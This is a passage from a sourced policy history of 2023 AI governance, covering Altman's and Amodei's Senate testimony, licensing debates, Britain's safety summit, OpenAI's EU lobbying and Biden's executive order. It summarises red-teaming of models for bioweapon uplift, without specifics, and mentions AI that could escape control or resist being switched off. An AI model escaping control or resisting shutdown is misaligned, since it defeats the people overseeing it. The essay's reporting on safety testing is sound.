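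Much of the plan depends on where the threshold lies, and Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define it. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a limit on the computing power that goes into a model and require a license above it. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the limit as algorithms improved. If a new method halves the computing power that a dangerous ability requires, a developer could build a model with that ability and stay under the old limit.

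Altman preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Such a threshold is closer to the real concern but harder to administer. Altman wanted licenses for developing models as well as releasing them, and although a regulator can count computing power in advance, a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. A test for persuasion might also have covered the models that Altman said did not need licenses, since Marcus had just told the senators about research in which existing chatbots changed their users' opinions.

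Altman also wanted the rules to reach beyond the United States. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent, and admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to adopt, because few companies could train the most advanced models, the chips they needed were scarce, and the country had power over the companies involved. He told Graham that this did not require a world organization, as long as the controls had global effect.

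OpenAI was more specific on May 22, when it called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

After the hearing, Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of the tests a model must pass before release. Altman (2023) did not provide one in *Questions for the Record*. He wrote that OpenAI was constantly refining its process, and that it sometimes set numerical targets and sometimes relied on broader judgment. He also enclosed the company's report on GPT-4's risks. He repeated his support for licensing the most capable future models, comparing it to licensing in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing.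 But he called the definition of those models an open question, and his answers to Kennedy on regulation did not mention a new agency. Five weeks after the hearing, OpenAI had still not given Congress a draft threshold or set of tests, the two things a licensing law would most need.

The outline was largely eight years old. Altman had proposed most of its elements in his 2015 essay:

| | 2015 essay | 2023 hearing |
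|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new agency | A new agency that grants and revokes licenses |
| Where strict rules begin | Beyond "a certain checkpoint" in development | Above a threshold of computing power or capability |
| What companies must show | Their current capabilities, at intervals | Passing results on safety tests |
| Outside checks | Third-party reviews of code | Independent audits |
| Other countries | Every government should adopt similar rules | Shared standards, with the IAEA as a precedent |

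### China and the call for a pause

Altman said far less about China in public than he had reportedly said to intelligence officials in 2017. In his opening remarks he said that powerful AI must reflect democratic values, and that "this means US leadership is critical". He agreed with Graham that China was doing AI research, but he described no Chinese AGI project. When Graham asked how AI could change warfare, he said the question was far outside his expertise.

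Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman first said that it could slow American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress". In 2015 he had played down a similar worry, writing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' head start.

The senators already knew about competition with China when Altman testified. Hawley mentioned AI development there before any witness spoke. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, said classified briefings on AI and national security "have abounded" and called the threats from adversaries "very real and urgent". He didn't say whether the briefings covered AGI or who had supplied the information in them, but Congress was clearly hearing about AI and security from the government's own experts as well as from the labs and advocates.

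The race argument came up most forcefully when Hawley asked about the open letter. Altman opposed a pause. He said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a calendar date, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Marcus conceded that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. The letter got its proposal discussed in the Senate, but senators, without prompting, cited the race with China as a reason to reject it.

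That afternoon, Altman briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks, according to The New York Times. He had dinner that evening with the committee's chairman, Mark Warner of Virginia, and more than a dozen other senators. Nobody has published what he told them about China or AGI.

### Did Altman want rules that would protect OpenAI?

Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Others were more suspicious. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* said many technology executives had made the same request, and called it a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it. Newsio (2023), reposting a CNBC report, noted that Altman's warm welcome had worried some AI experts.

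The more serious charge was regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A license can protect established companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost $10 million for each model. OpenAI, with $13 billion from Microsoft, could easily pay that, but the expense might bankrupt a startup. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman's proposals could favor established companies like his. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said.

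Several people at the hearing worried that regulation would end up serving the large AI companies. Marcus warned that burdensome rules could "keep out the little players" while achieving nothing. Hawley said industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Kennedy had earlier given the critics an example when he asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new system himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

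Altman answered the charge by saying that the threshold would exempt smaller developers. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that rules should not slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* describes the plan the same way. Altman had also called for a new agency in 2015, before he had an AI company to protect, which supports his answer. IBM's opposition also fits poorly with the idea that big companies were seeking protection, although IBM was not competing to build the most advanced models.

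The exemption is a good answer for a university group or a company that builds products on someone else's model. It is weaker for a startup that hopes to overtake OpenAI, because that startup would cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival. The effect depends on how much the license adds to the other costs of competing. Altman told Booker that few companies could afford to train frontier models anyway, which suggests that a license would exclude few additional companies. But he also saw an advantage in having only a few leading developers, since the government would have fewer to watch, so the proposal could have been both sincere and very good for OpenAI.

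### What Congress did next

Congress did not create a licensing agency, though Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker all supported some kind of AI regulator at the hearing. Pillsbury told its clients that the senators' positions echoed Altman's testimony. Welch had already introduced a bill for a commission to regulate digital platforms the year before, so his support can't be credited to Altman. He and Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced the bill two days after the hearing. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law that included licensing by an independent body, close to what Altman had proposed, but neither their plan nor the Welch-Bennet bill became law.

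Blumenthal had predicted some of the difficulty, saying that Congress could create ten new agencies but companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, when he stressed the danger of ill-considered rules that slowed American companies down, Fortune (2025) reported.

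## May to November 2023: Altman's world tour and the meetings in London and Brussels

Altman left on a world tour within days of his Senate testimony. Over four weeks in May and June, he and his colleagues visited 25 cities in 22 countries and met dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). By mid-April, before the hearing, he had a list of 17 cities to visit and had met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023).

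Altman took much the same message to many governments within a month, so the differences in their responses were probably due partly to the governments themselves.

### The route and the official accounts

After Rio de Janeiro, Lagos and Lisbon, Altman spent the week of May 22 in Madrid, London, Paris, Warsaw and Munich, according to Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI*. He met Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Rishi Sunak of Britain, Mateusz Morawiecki of Poland and Emmanuel Macron of France. Newsday (2023) reported that he had also met Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, by the time he reached Tel Aviv on June 5. He planned to visit Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea that week. Quartz reported meetings with Narendra Modi of India and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea.

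No safety advocate appears in these accounts as a go-between, and the leaders had their own reasons to see Altman. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer software product in history, according to Fortune (2023), and OpenAI was looking for a country to host its European headquarters.

The official accounts are short, and some cover only ordinary technology policy. Sánchez and Altman discussed economic growth, inequality and the risks to democracy, according to the Spanish government's summary, La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The English translation says "the chief executive" defended the need for a global supervisory body for AI. This probably means Sánchez rather than Altman, since the same passage has the chief executive praising Spain's record on regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European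 Commission, wrote that "we must mitigate risks and build trust", according to Goyal's *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* (2023). Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in Entrepreneur India's *AI Posterboy In Town* (2023), that he and Modi discussed India's technology industry and how the country could benefit from AI.

Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, told Altman that AI carried "many risks to humanity". Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, spoke by phone to both Altman and Elon Musk, then said he would set up a team to discuss a national AI policy for civilian and military purposes. He wanted to make Israel a global power in AI, as it already was in cyber technology. People who worry about attention hazards fear this kind of reaction, though Netanyahu may have had the plan before either call.

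### A nuclear-style agency and an invitation to China

Altman set out his position most fully at Tel Aviv University. He warned that the coming decade could bring a "superintelligence that is not really well aligned" with society's needs. He repeated his call for a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he said should license only systems at the frontier of computing power and technique. He also said it would be "a mistake to go put heavy regulation on the field ...".

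OpenAI wrote afterward that the policymakers it met supported exploring a global framework for powerful future systems and wanted safety commitments from the leading labs. OpenAI had just proposed such a framework, so it had an interest in reporting that policymakers agreed, but Sánchez's apparent call for a global supervisor gives its account some support.

In New Delhi on June 7, Altman also encouraged governments to fund AI, saying that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, 2023). He was talking about research to improve services such as health care, not a national project to build AGI.

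Three days later he spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. He said that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" and that China should help shape safety rules, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). He predicted that within a decade AGI might surpass human experts "in nearly every domain" and could eventually produce more than some of the largest companies, Global Times reported.

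In May Altman had told American senators that AGI might be a long way off, but he gave the Chinese researchers a more definite forecast. He had already published almost the same forecast with Brockman and Sutskever on May 22. His tone was also very different from 2017, when he reportedly told American intelligence officials that China was running a crash program for AGI. He may have changed his mind about China, or adapted his argument to his audience.

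Other Westerners also discussed advanced AI in Beijing, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to warn about it; Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute; and a representative of Anthropic, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. If raising the subject there was risky, the labs and the advocates were both responsible.

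### How Britain's position changed

The British case comes closest to showing who changed a government's mind, because Britain's position shifted visibly within months and several people involved have explained why.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The British government publishes a "pro-innovation" policy paper on AI. |
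| May 24 | Sunak meets Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. |
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction. All three lab chiefs sign it. |
| Early June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety while visiting Washington. |
| October 26 | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech and announces an AI Safety Institute. |
| November 1–2 | Ministers and company leaders meet at Bletchley Park. |

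More than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Musk, signed the March letter. They wrote that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. The government's policy paper, published at about the same time, left AI to existing regulators.

On May 24, Altman spoke at University College London and then went to Downing Street, where Sunak and the three chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this the prime minister's first public acknowledgment of an existential threat from AI. The text does not show who raised the subject. The government published it as a joint statement with the companies, so the lab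 chiefs may have influenced its wording as well as the conversation.

Sunak was already interested in AI before the meeting. He had raised it with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan a few days earlier, and his government had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the chief executives agreed to help. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he told broadcasters on May 30 that AI had to be safe and secure, and gave this as his reason for the meeting: "That's why I met last week with the CEOs of major AI companies".

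Sunak shared the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed the statement, and described the government as still "keenly light touch".

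An advocacy group organized the statement, and the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave it much of its weight, so it can't count as evidence of the advocates' or the labs' influence alone. If Sunak would have ignored it had either contribution been missing, both were necessary and the credit can't be divided between them. The phrase "existential threats" appeared in the announcement of May 24, six days before the statement came out, so the statement can't have prompted it. The phrase could have come from the advocates' March letter, Hinton's warnings or the lab chiefs themselves.

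### What officials and advisers said about the cause

The best evidence of the labs' influence comes from Sunak. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said at the Royal Society that some experts thought the most extreme risks would never happen, but that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of them. He gave these warnings as a reason for policy, and his government had not spoken publicly in these terms before it met the lab chiefs.

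Sunak was also defending decisions he had already made, and he relied on more than the developers' word. He quoted the extinction statement just before this passage, and the government published its own analysis of the risks that day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

Downing Street staff had heard similar warnings earlier and less formally. James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser there, was one of the outsiders recruited by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, some of whom were frightened and believed superintelligence was much closer than people were saying in public. Phillips doesn't date the conversations, but Cummings was recruiting in early 2020, so they may well have begun before ChatGPT. If his account is right, the British government learned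 what was at stake with AGI partly from the labs' ordinary staff rather than their leaders. He doesn't show that the concern reached Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, and he was arguing for tighter regulation when he wrote.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, connected the government with the AI companies in 2023. According to TIME, he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies and helped design the taskforce that spring. He told the magazine that governments had established ways of communicating with each other but had none for OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. Sunak later made him one of two representatives for the summit. Six days after it ended, Clifford explained its purpose to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said that existing models had surprised even their makers,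 that companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024, and that nobody could know in advance what those models would be able to do. Brockman had made a similar argument to Congress in 2018, based on growing computing power.

Dragoș Tudorache, a leading negotiator of the EU's AI law, gave more credit to the advocates. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports him saying that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache had a rival approach to defend, and his only evidence was the order of events, which is equally consistent with the Downing Street meeting having prompted Sunak.

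Advocates and outside scientists did gain influence inside the government once it had decided to act. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant in charge of digital technology, told the committee that officials got to know Yoshua Bengio through Hogarth's advisory board. Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, had signed both the March letter and the extinction statement. In a June report that Phillips helped write, the Tony Blair Institute urged that the taskforce answer directly to the prime minister.

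Other reasons had little to do with anyone's warnings. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Critics thought he was courting technology companies to help a weak economy and restore British influence after Brexit. Two days after meeting the lab chiefs, Sunak discussed opportunities for growth with Sundar Pichai of Google, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). In 2026, on the podcast Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith, Sunak told Smith, the president of Microsoft, that AI had interested him since he worked in California and that on taking office he had wanted to position Britain well. By then he was a former prime minister with advisory jobs at both Anthropic and Microsoft, PoliticsHome reported, so he had some reason to be tactful about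 the companies' role.

The lab chiefs' warnings seem unlikely to have been enough on their own, given how other governments on Altman's tour reacted. Sánchez and Macron met Altman in the same week, and neither responded by founding an institute to test models for catastrophic risks. Britain differed in having DeepMind in London, advisers who had been listening to AI researchers for some time, and a prime minister looking for an international role. Most likely, the labs did much to convince the British government of the risks, advocates added public pressure and a sentence for Sunak to quote, and the government's own ambitions determined how it responded.

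### What came of the Bletchley Park summit

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. Nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. China did not attend the session on testing. Clifford said the organizers had always meant the session for countries with aligned values, since Western labs did not operate in China.

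Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", according to Kinnard (2023). Perrigo noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the testing agreement had few details. It wasn't binding, and Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". He wanted governments to do the testing partly because private companies lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that some of the tests required. He also said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, but that its competitors had since caught up enough that it would be under great commercial pressure to release the next model sooner.

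The labs kept control of what they gave the government. It did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because officials thought they could test a model in the form the public would use.

Sunak refused to go further. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said in October, and the following month the government left a narrow AI bill that the committee had recommended out of its legislative program. Altman had urged the Senate to require licenses for the most powerful models, but Britain accepted the lab chiefs' warning about danger and chose voluntary cooperation with them instead. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership.

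### OpenAI's private requests to Brussels

In Brussels, OpenAI faced a nearly finished law. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and "high-risk" systems must meet strict requirements, such as human oversight. A general-purpose model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is hard to classify because its maker doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen job applicants. Lawmakers could place the main burden on the company that built the model or on the company that used it for something risky. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all wanted the burden to fall on the company using the model.

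Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained records of OpenAI's lobbying through freedom of information requests. He described them in June 2023 in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It made several specific requests:

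- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI thought that rules on labeling AI content were enough.
- Companies should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from, or writing job descriptions.

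The requests concerned the regulation of existing products, and none that Perrigo describes involved AGI. OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, left out the disputed amendment and gave the makers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had asked for similar things and had much larger lobbying operations, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused this outcome.

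Altman's own intervention was clumsier. In London in May, he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and the threat does not seem to have won him anything. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, arranged to see him in San Francisco in June to discuss the act and a voluntary pact, according to Inquirer's *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023).

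EU leaders had heard the wider warnings too. Clifford told the parliamentary committee that von der Leyen had used her annual address to describe the risks of AI in much the same terms as Sunak. But the EU already had a detailed law in progress, so OpenAI's dealings with officials in Brussels were mostly about the law's clauses.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the company's public and private positions conflicted. He said OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when they proposed to make those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers and had based its comments on its experience with GPT-3. It added that the act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company supported the EU's aim of making AI safe.

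The timing partly supports OpenAI. The company wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, about a model far weaker than those he wanted licensed. A company can believe without contradiction that future systems need strict control and that a program for drafting job descriptions doesn't. Altman expressed both views openly in Tel Aviv. But by May 2023 OpenAI was selling GPT-4, and Altman was still criticizing the one major law that was close to binding his company, while the strict rules he favored depended on an agency that did not exist. OpenAI's reply did not address that difference.

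## July 2023 to early 2024: Amodei's Senate testimony and the ties between labs and safety advocates

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Altman testified, Dario Amodei appeared before the same Senate subcommittee. Altman had been vague about when AI might become dangerous, but Amodei told the senators that within two to three years it could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Five senators attended, compared with 13 in May, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

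Two computer scientists and safety advocates, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside Amodei that afternoon. Both had warned publicly about losing control of AI, and all three witnesses had signed the extinction statement in May.

### Three periods of risk

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI's risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, had already arrived or soon would. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. He added that such skills could shift the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and escape control, which at the extreme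 could threaten all of humanity.

Amodei asked the senators to focus on the medium term. He wrote that the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant to make policy on directly, and that governments could practice on the nearer ones. He put no date on the long-term risks in writing, though at the hearing he said that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". His written statement never uses the term AGI, but it covers much of the same ground and includes a date.

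Amodei based the date on the pace of progress. He measured an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates would increase power about 5.7-fold a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20-fold at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). Power would therefore grow between 32-fold, at the low rate over two years, and 8,000-fold, at the high rate over three.

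That range is very wide, and it describes what goes into a model rather than what the model can do for a would-be attacker. Greg Brockman had made a similar argument from growing computing power in 2018. Amodei told the senators that he had helped document the trend at OpenAI that year, so this part of the message came from the labs' own research.

He also explained why Anthropic built the technology if the risks were so severe, a question he expected from the senators. He said that the benefits would be profound, that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries, and that a company had to work at the frontier to develop good safety methods and anticipate dangers.

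### The biology study

Anthropic had commissioned the study behind the warning from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Gryphon's executive chair, the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande, later described the work to senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023).

His team wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge at every stage of developing and using a biological weapon. A model can give a different answer each time, so the testers asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) adds that experts spent more than 150 hours on the project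 over six months, using a secure version of the model without the public version's protective monitoring.

A second test gave the best evidence that the models were improving. The testers asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that if his team had run the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

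Amodei told the senators that current models could fill in some of the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably", and that, by "straightforward extrapolation", models in two to three years might fill in all of them. Anthropic kept the details private because they were sensitive, and Amodei offered a fuller briefing to any senator who wanted one. That was a reasonable precaution, but the public and any senator who skipped the briefing had to take the company's word for how large the effect was.

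Casagrande acknowledged that the study could not show whether the information was enough to help an attacker, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. RAND, a research organization that has long advised the government, worked with Gryphon to test this by asking teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better but did no better on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because few teams took part.

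Later work did not settle the forecast either. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The period covered by Amodei's forecast still had more than a year left.

The study came from a lab and an ordinary biosecurity firm, which is evidence that the message was independent of the safety advocates. But Amodei also noted in his statement that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. Matheny was already close to the advocates' donors, and two months after Amodei's hearing he took a role overseeing Anthropic.

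Officials also heard about the danger in private. Amodei said Anthropic had briefed a number of them, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Casagrande went to the White House that spring with a box of test tubes containing the ingredients for a potential pandemic, which a chatbot had helped him identify. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the visit. His demonstration may well have impressed officials more than the public testimony did.

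### What the three witnesses wanted

Amodei made three requests of the United States. It should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, which foreign governments or criminals might steal. It should also impose strict tests on its own companies, and the lead gained by securing the supply chain would give it room to do so. Finally, it should fund research on measurement to make the tests meaningful, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it.

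Amodei wanted new models to pass tests both during training and before release, with tests for national security risks coming first. He admitted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that "this may be a necessary outcome". Few chief executives ask for rules that they admit could slow their own companies, though these rules would have slowed his competitors too.

| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
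|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The standards agency NIST to oversee testing; no firm view on a new agency | A single new agency, with licenses | A new agency, with licenses |
| Before release | Mandatory safety tests, some run by outsiders and government experts | Independent audits; limits on releasing large models openly | Outside tests, and eventually proof of safety |
| After release | Recall if the tests prove wrong | Legal liability for harm | Forced recall of systems that break the rules |
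| Research | Better ways to measure danger | As much money for safety as for capabilities; nonprofit labs to work on defenses | Companies would pay for it to avoid recalls |
| Other countries | Keep chips and models from adversaries | Safety rules agreed with China; defensive research with allies | An international coordinating body |

Altman had asked for licenses, and so did both professors. Amodei did not, and his co-founder Jack Clark had tweeted in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". But under Amodei's plan, a company could not release a model until it passed the government's tests, so a pass would have worked much like a license. Companies would still have been free to start training without permission.

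The witnesses also differed over China. Amodei argued for chip controls on the assumption that China was a dangerous rival, while Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, said that "we've slightly overstated the level of threat". He said that Chinese developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems and were strongest in surveillance. Bengio wanted to agree on safety measures with China first. The lab's argument on China did not come from the safety advocates.

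### What the senators took from it

The senators pursued the biological warning less than Amodei had hoped. Blumenthal's first question to all three witnesses was about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and Nashville's musicians. Josh Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, which news outlets had reported as $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. He then asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei replied that moving chip factories to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, and that the country needed to go faster.

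The senators' press releases had similar priorities. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, led with big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving overseas. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, put election security first. By contrast, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commended the senators and witnesses for discussing existential risk.

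Blumenthal's view of the risks had changed the most since May, when he interpreted Altman's line about humanity's existence as a warning about jobs. Now he spoke of AI that could resist being switched off or create a pandemic virus on its own, and he said the witnesses' written statements reinforced such fears. He also mentioned a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested for biological dangers. But he conflated the witnesses' warnings when he said of superhuman AI, "We're perhaps just a couple of years away," and claimed that all three agreed it was not decades off. Amodei's two-year estimate was for biological misuse, and Bengio answered that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades.

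Amodei, Bengio, Russell and two months of public debate could all have contributed to Blumenthal's alarm. But near the end of the hearing he cited a detail specific to Anthropic's study when he asked whether the law should require expert testers. He said Anthropic had used leading specialists, while another company had apparently relied on graduate students.

### From voluntary promises to Biden's order

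Four days before the hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their systems for dangers such as misuse in biology and cyberattacks, and to start watermarking AI-generated content. Anthropic wrote that it was pleased to "advocate for and join" the commitments. Its claim to have advocated for them is its own account, but it is plausible, since Anthropic had been briefing officials on biological risk. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei said Congress could go further by making tests mandatory for every company.

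Clark took a similar message to the United Nations Security Council that month, at a meeting on AI that Britain had called. He told members that they could not leave AI development solely to private companies, and that governments needed to be able to test AI themselves. Rishi Sunak's government had met Amodei in May and was preparing its summit, so Clark had no obvious need for an advocate to introduce him.

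In the autumn Chuck Schumer brought company leaders, researchers and campaigners to a series of Senate forums closed to the press and public. Altman attended the first, in September. Casagrande, the contractor who had carried out Anthropic's study, submitted his statement to a December 6 forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios", which brought the study to senators again. The forums are hard for outsiders to assess because the written statements show what the guests wanted to say but little about how senators responded.

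The labs' and the advocates' messages came closest to becoming binding policy in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. A company with 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach that threshold. The order required only reports, and included neither the test that Amodei had wanted models to have to pass nor the license that Altman had asked for.

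The best-documented contributors to that part of the order worked at RAND. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. The fullest public summary is a hostile letter from Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that it contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress that September. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

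RAND and Politico differ mainly on how much of the order RAND's staff wrote, and neither describes RAND as the only author. In a headline linked in Muffett's *Retrospective*, Politico Magazine called Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, the man behind the order. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire (2023), saw the order's 111-page length as an attempt to paper over tension between rival factions. The order overlaps with Anthropic's requests on testing and a larger role for NIST, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI drafted the text.

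### Shared money and shared people

RAND matters here because of its ties to both groups. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described many of these ties. Open Philanthropy was at the center of them. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made risks from advanced AI one of its main concerns.

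Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for work on AI safety. In 2021, Moskovitz also joined Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

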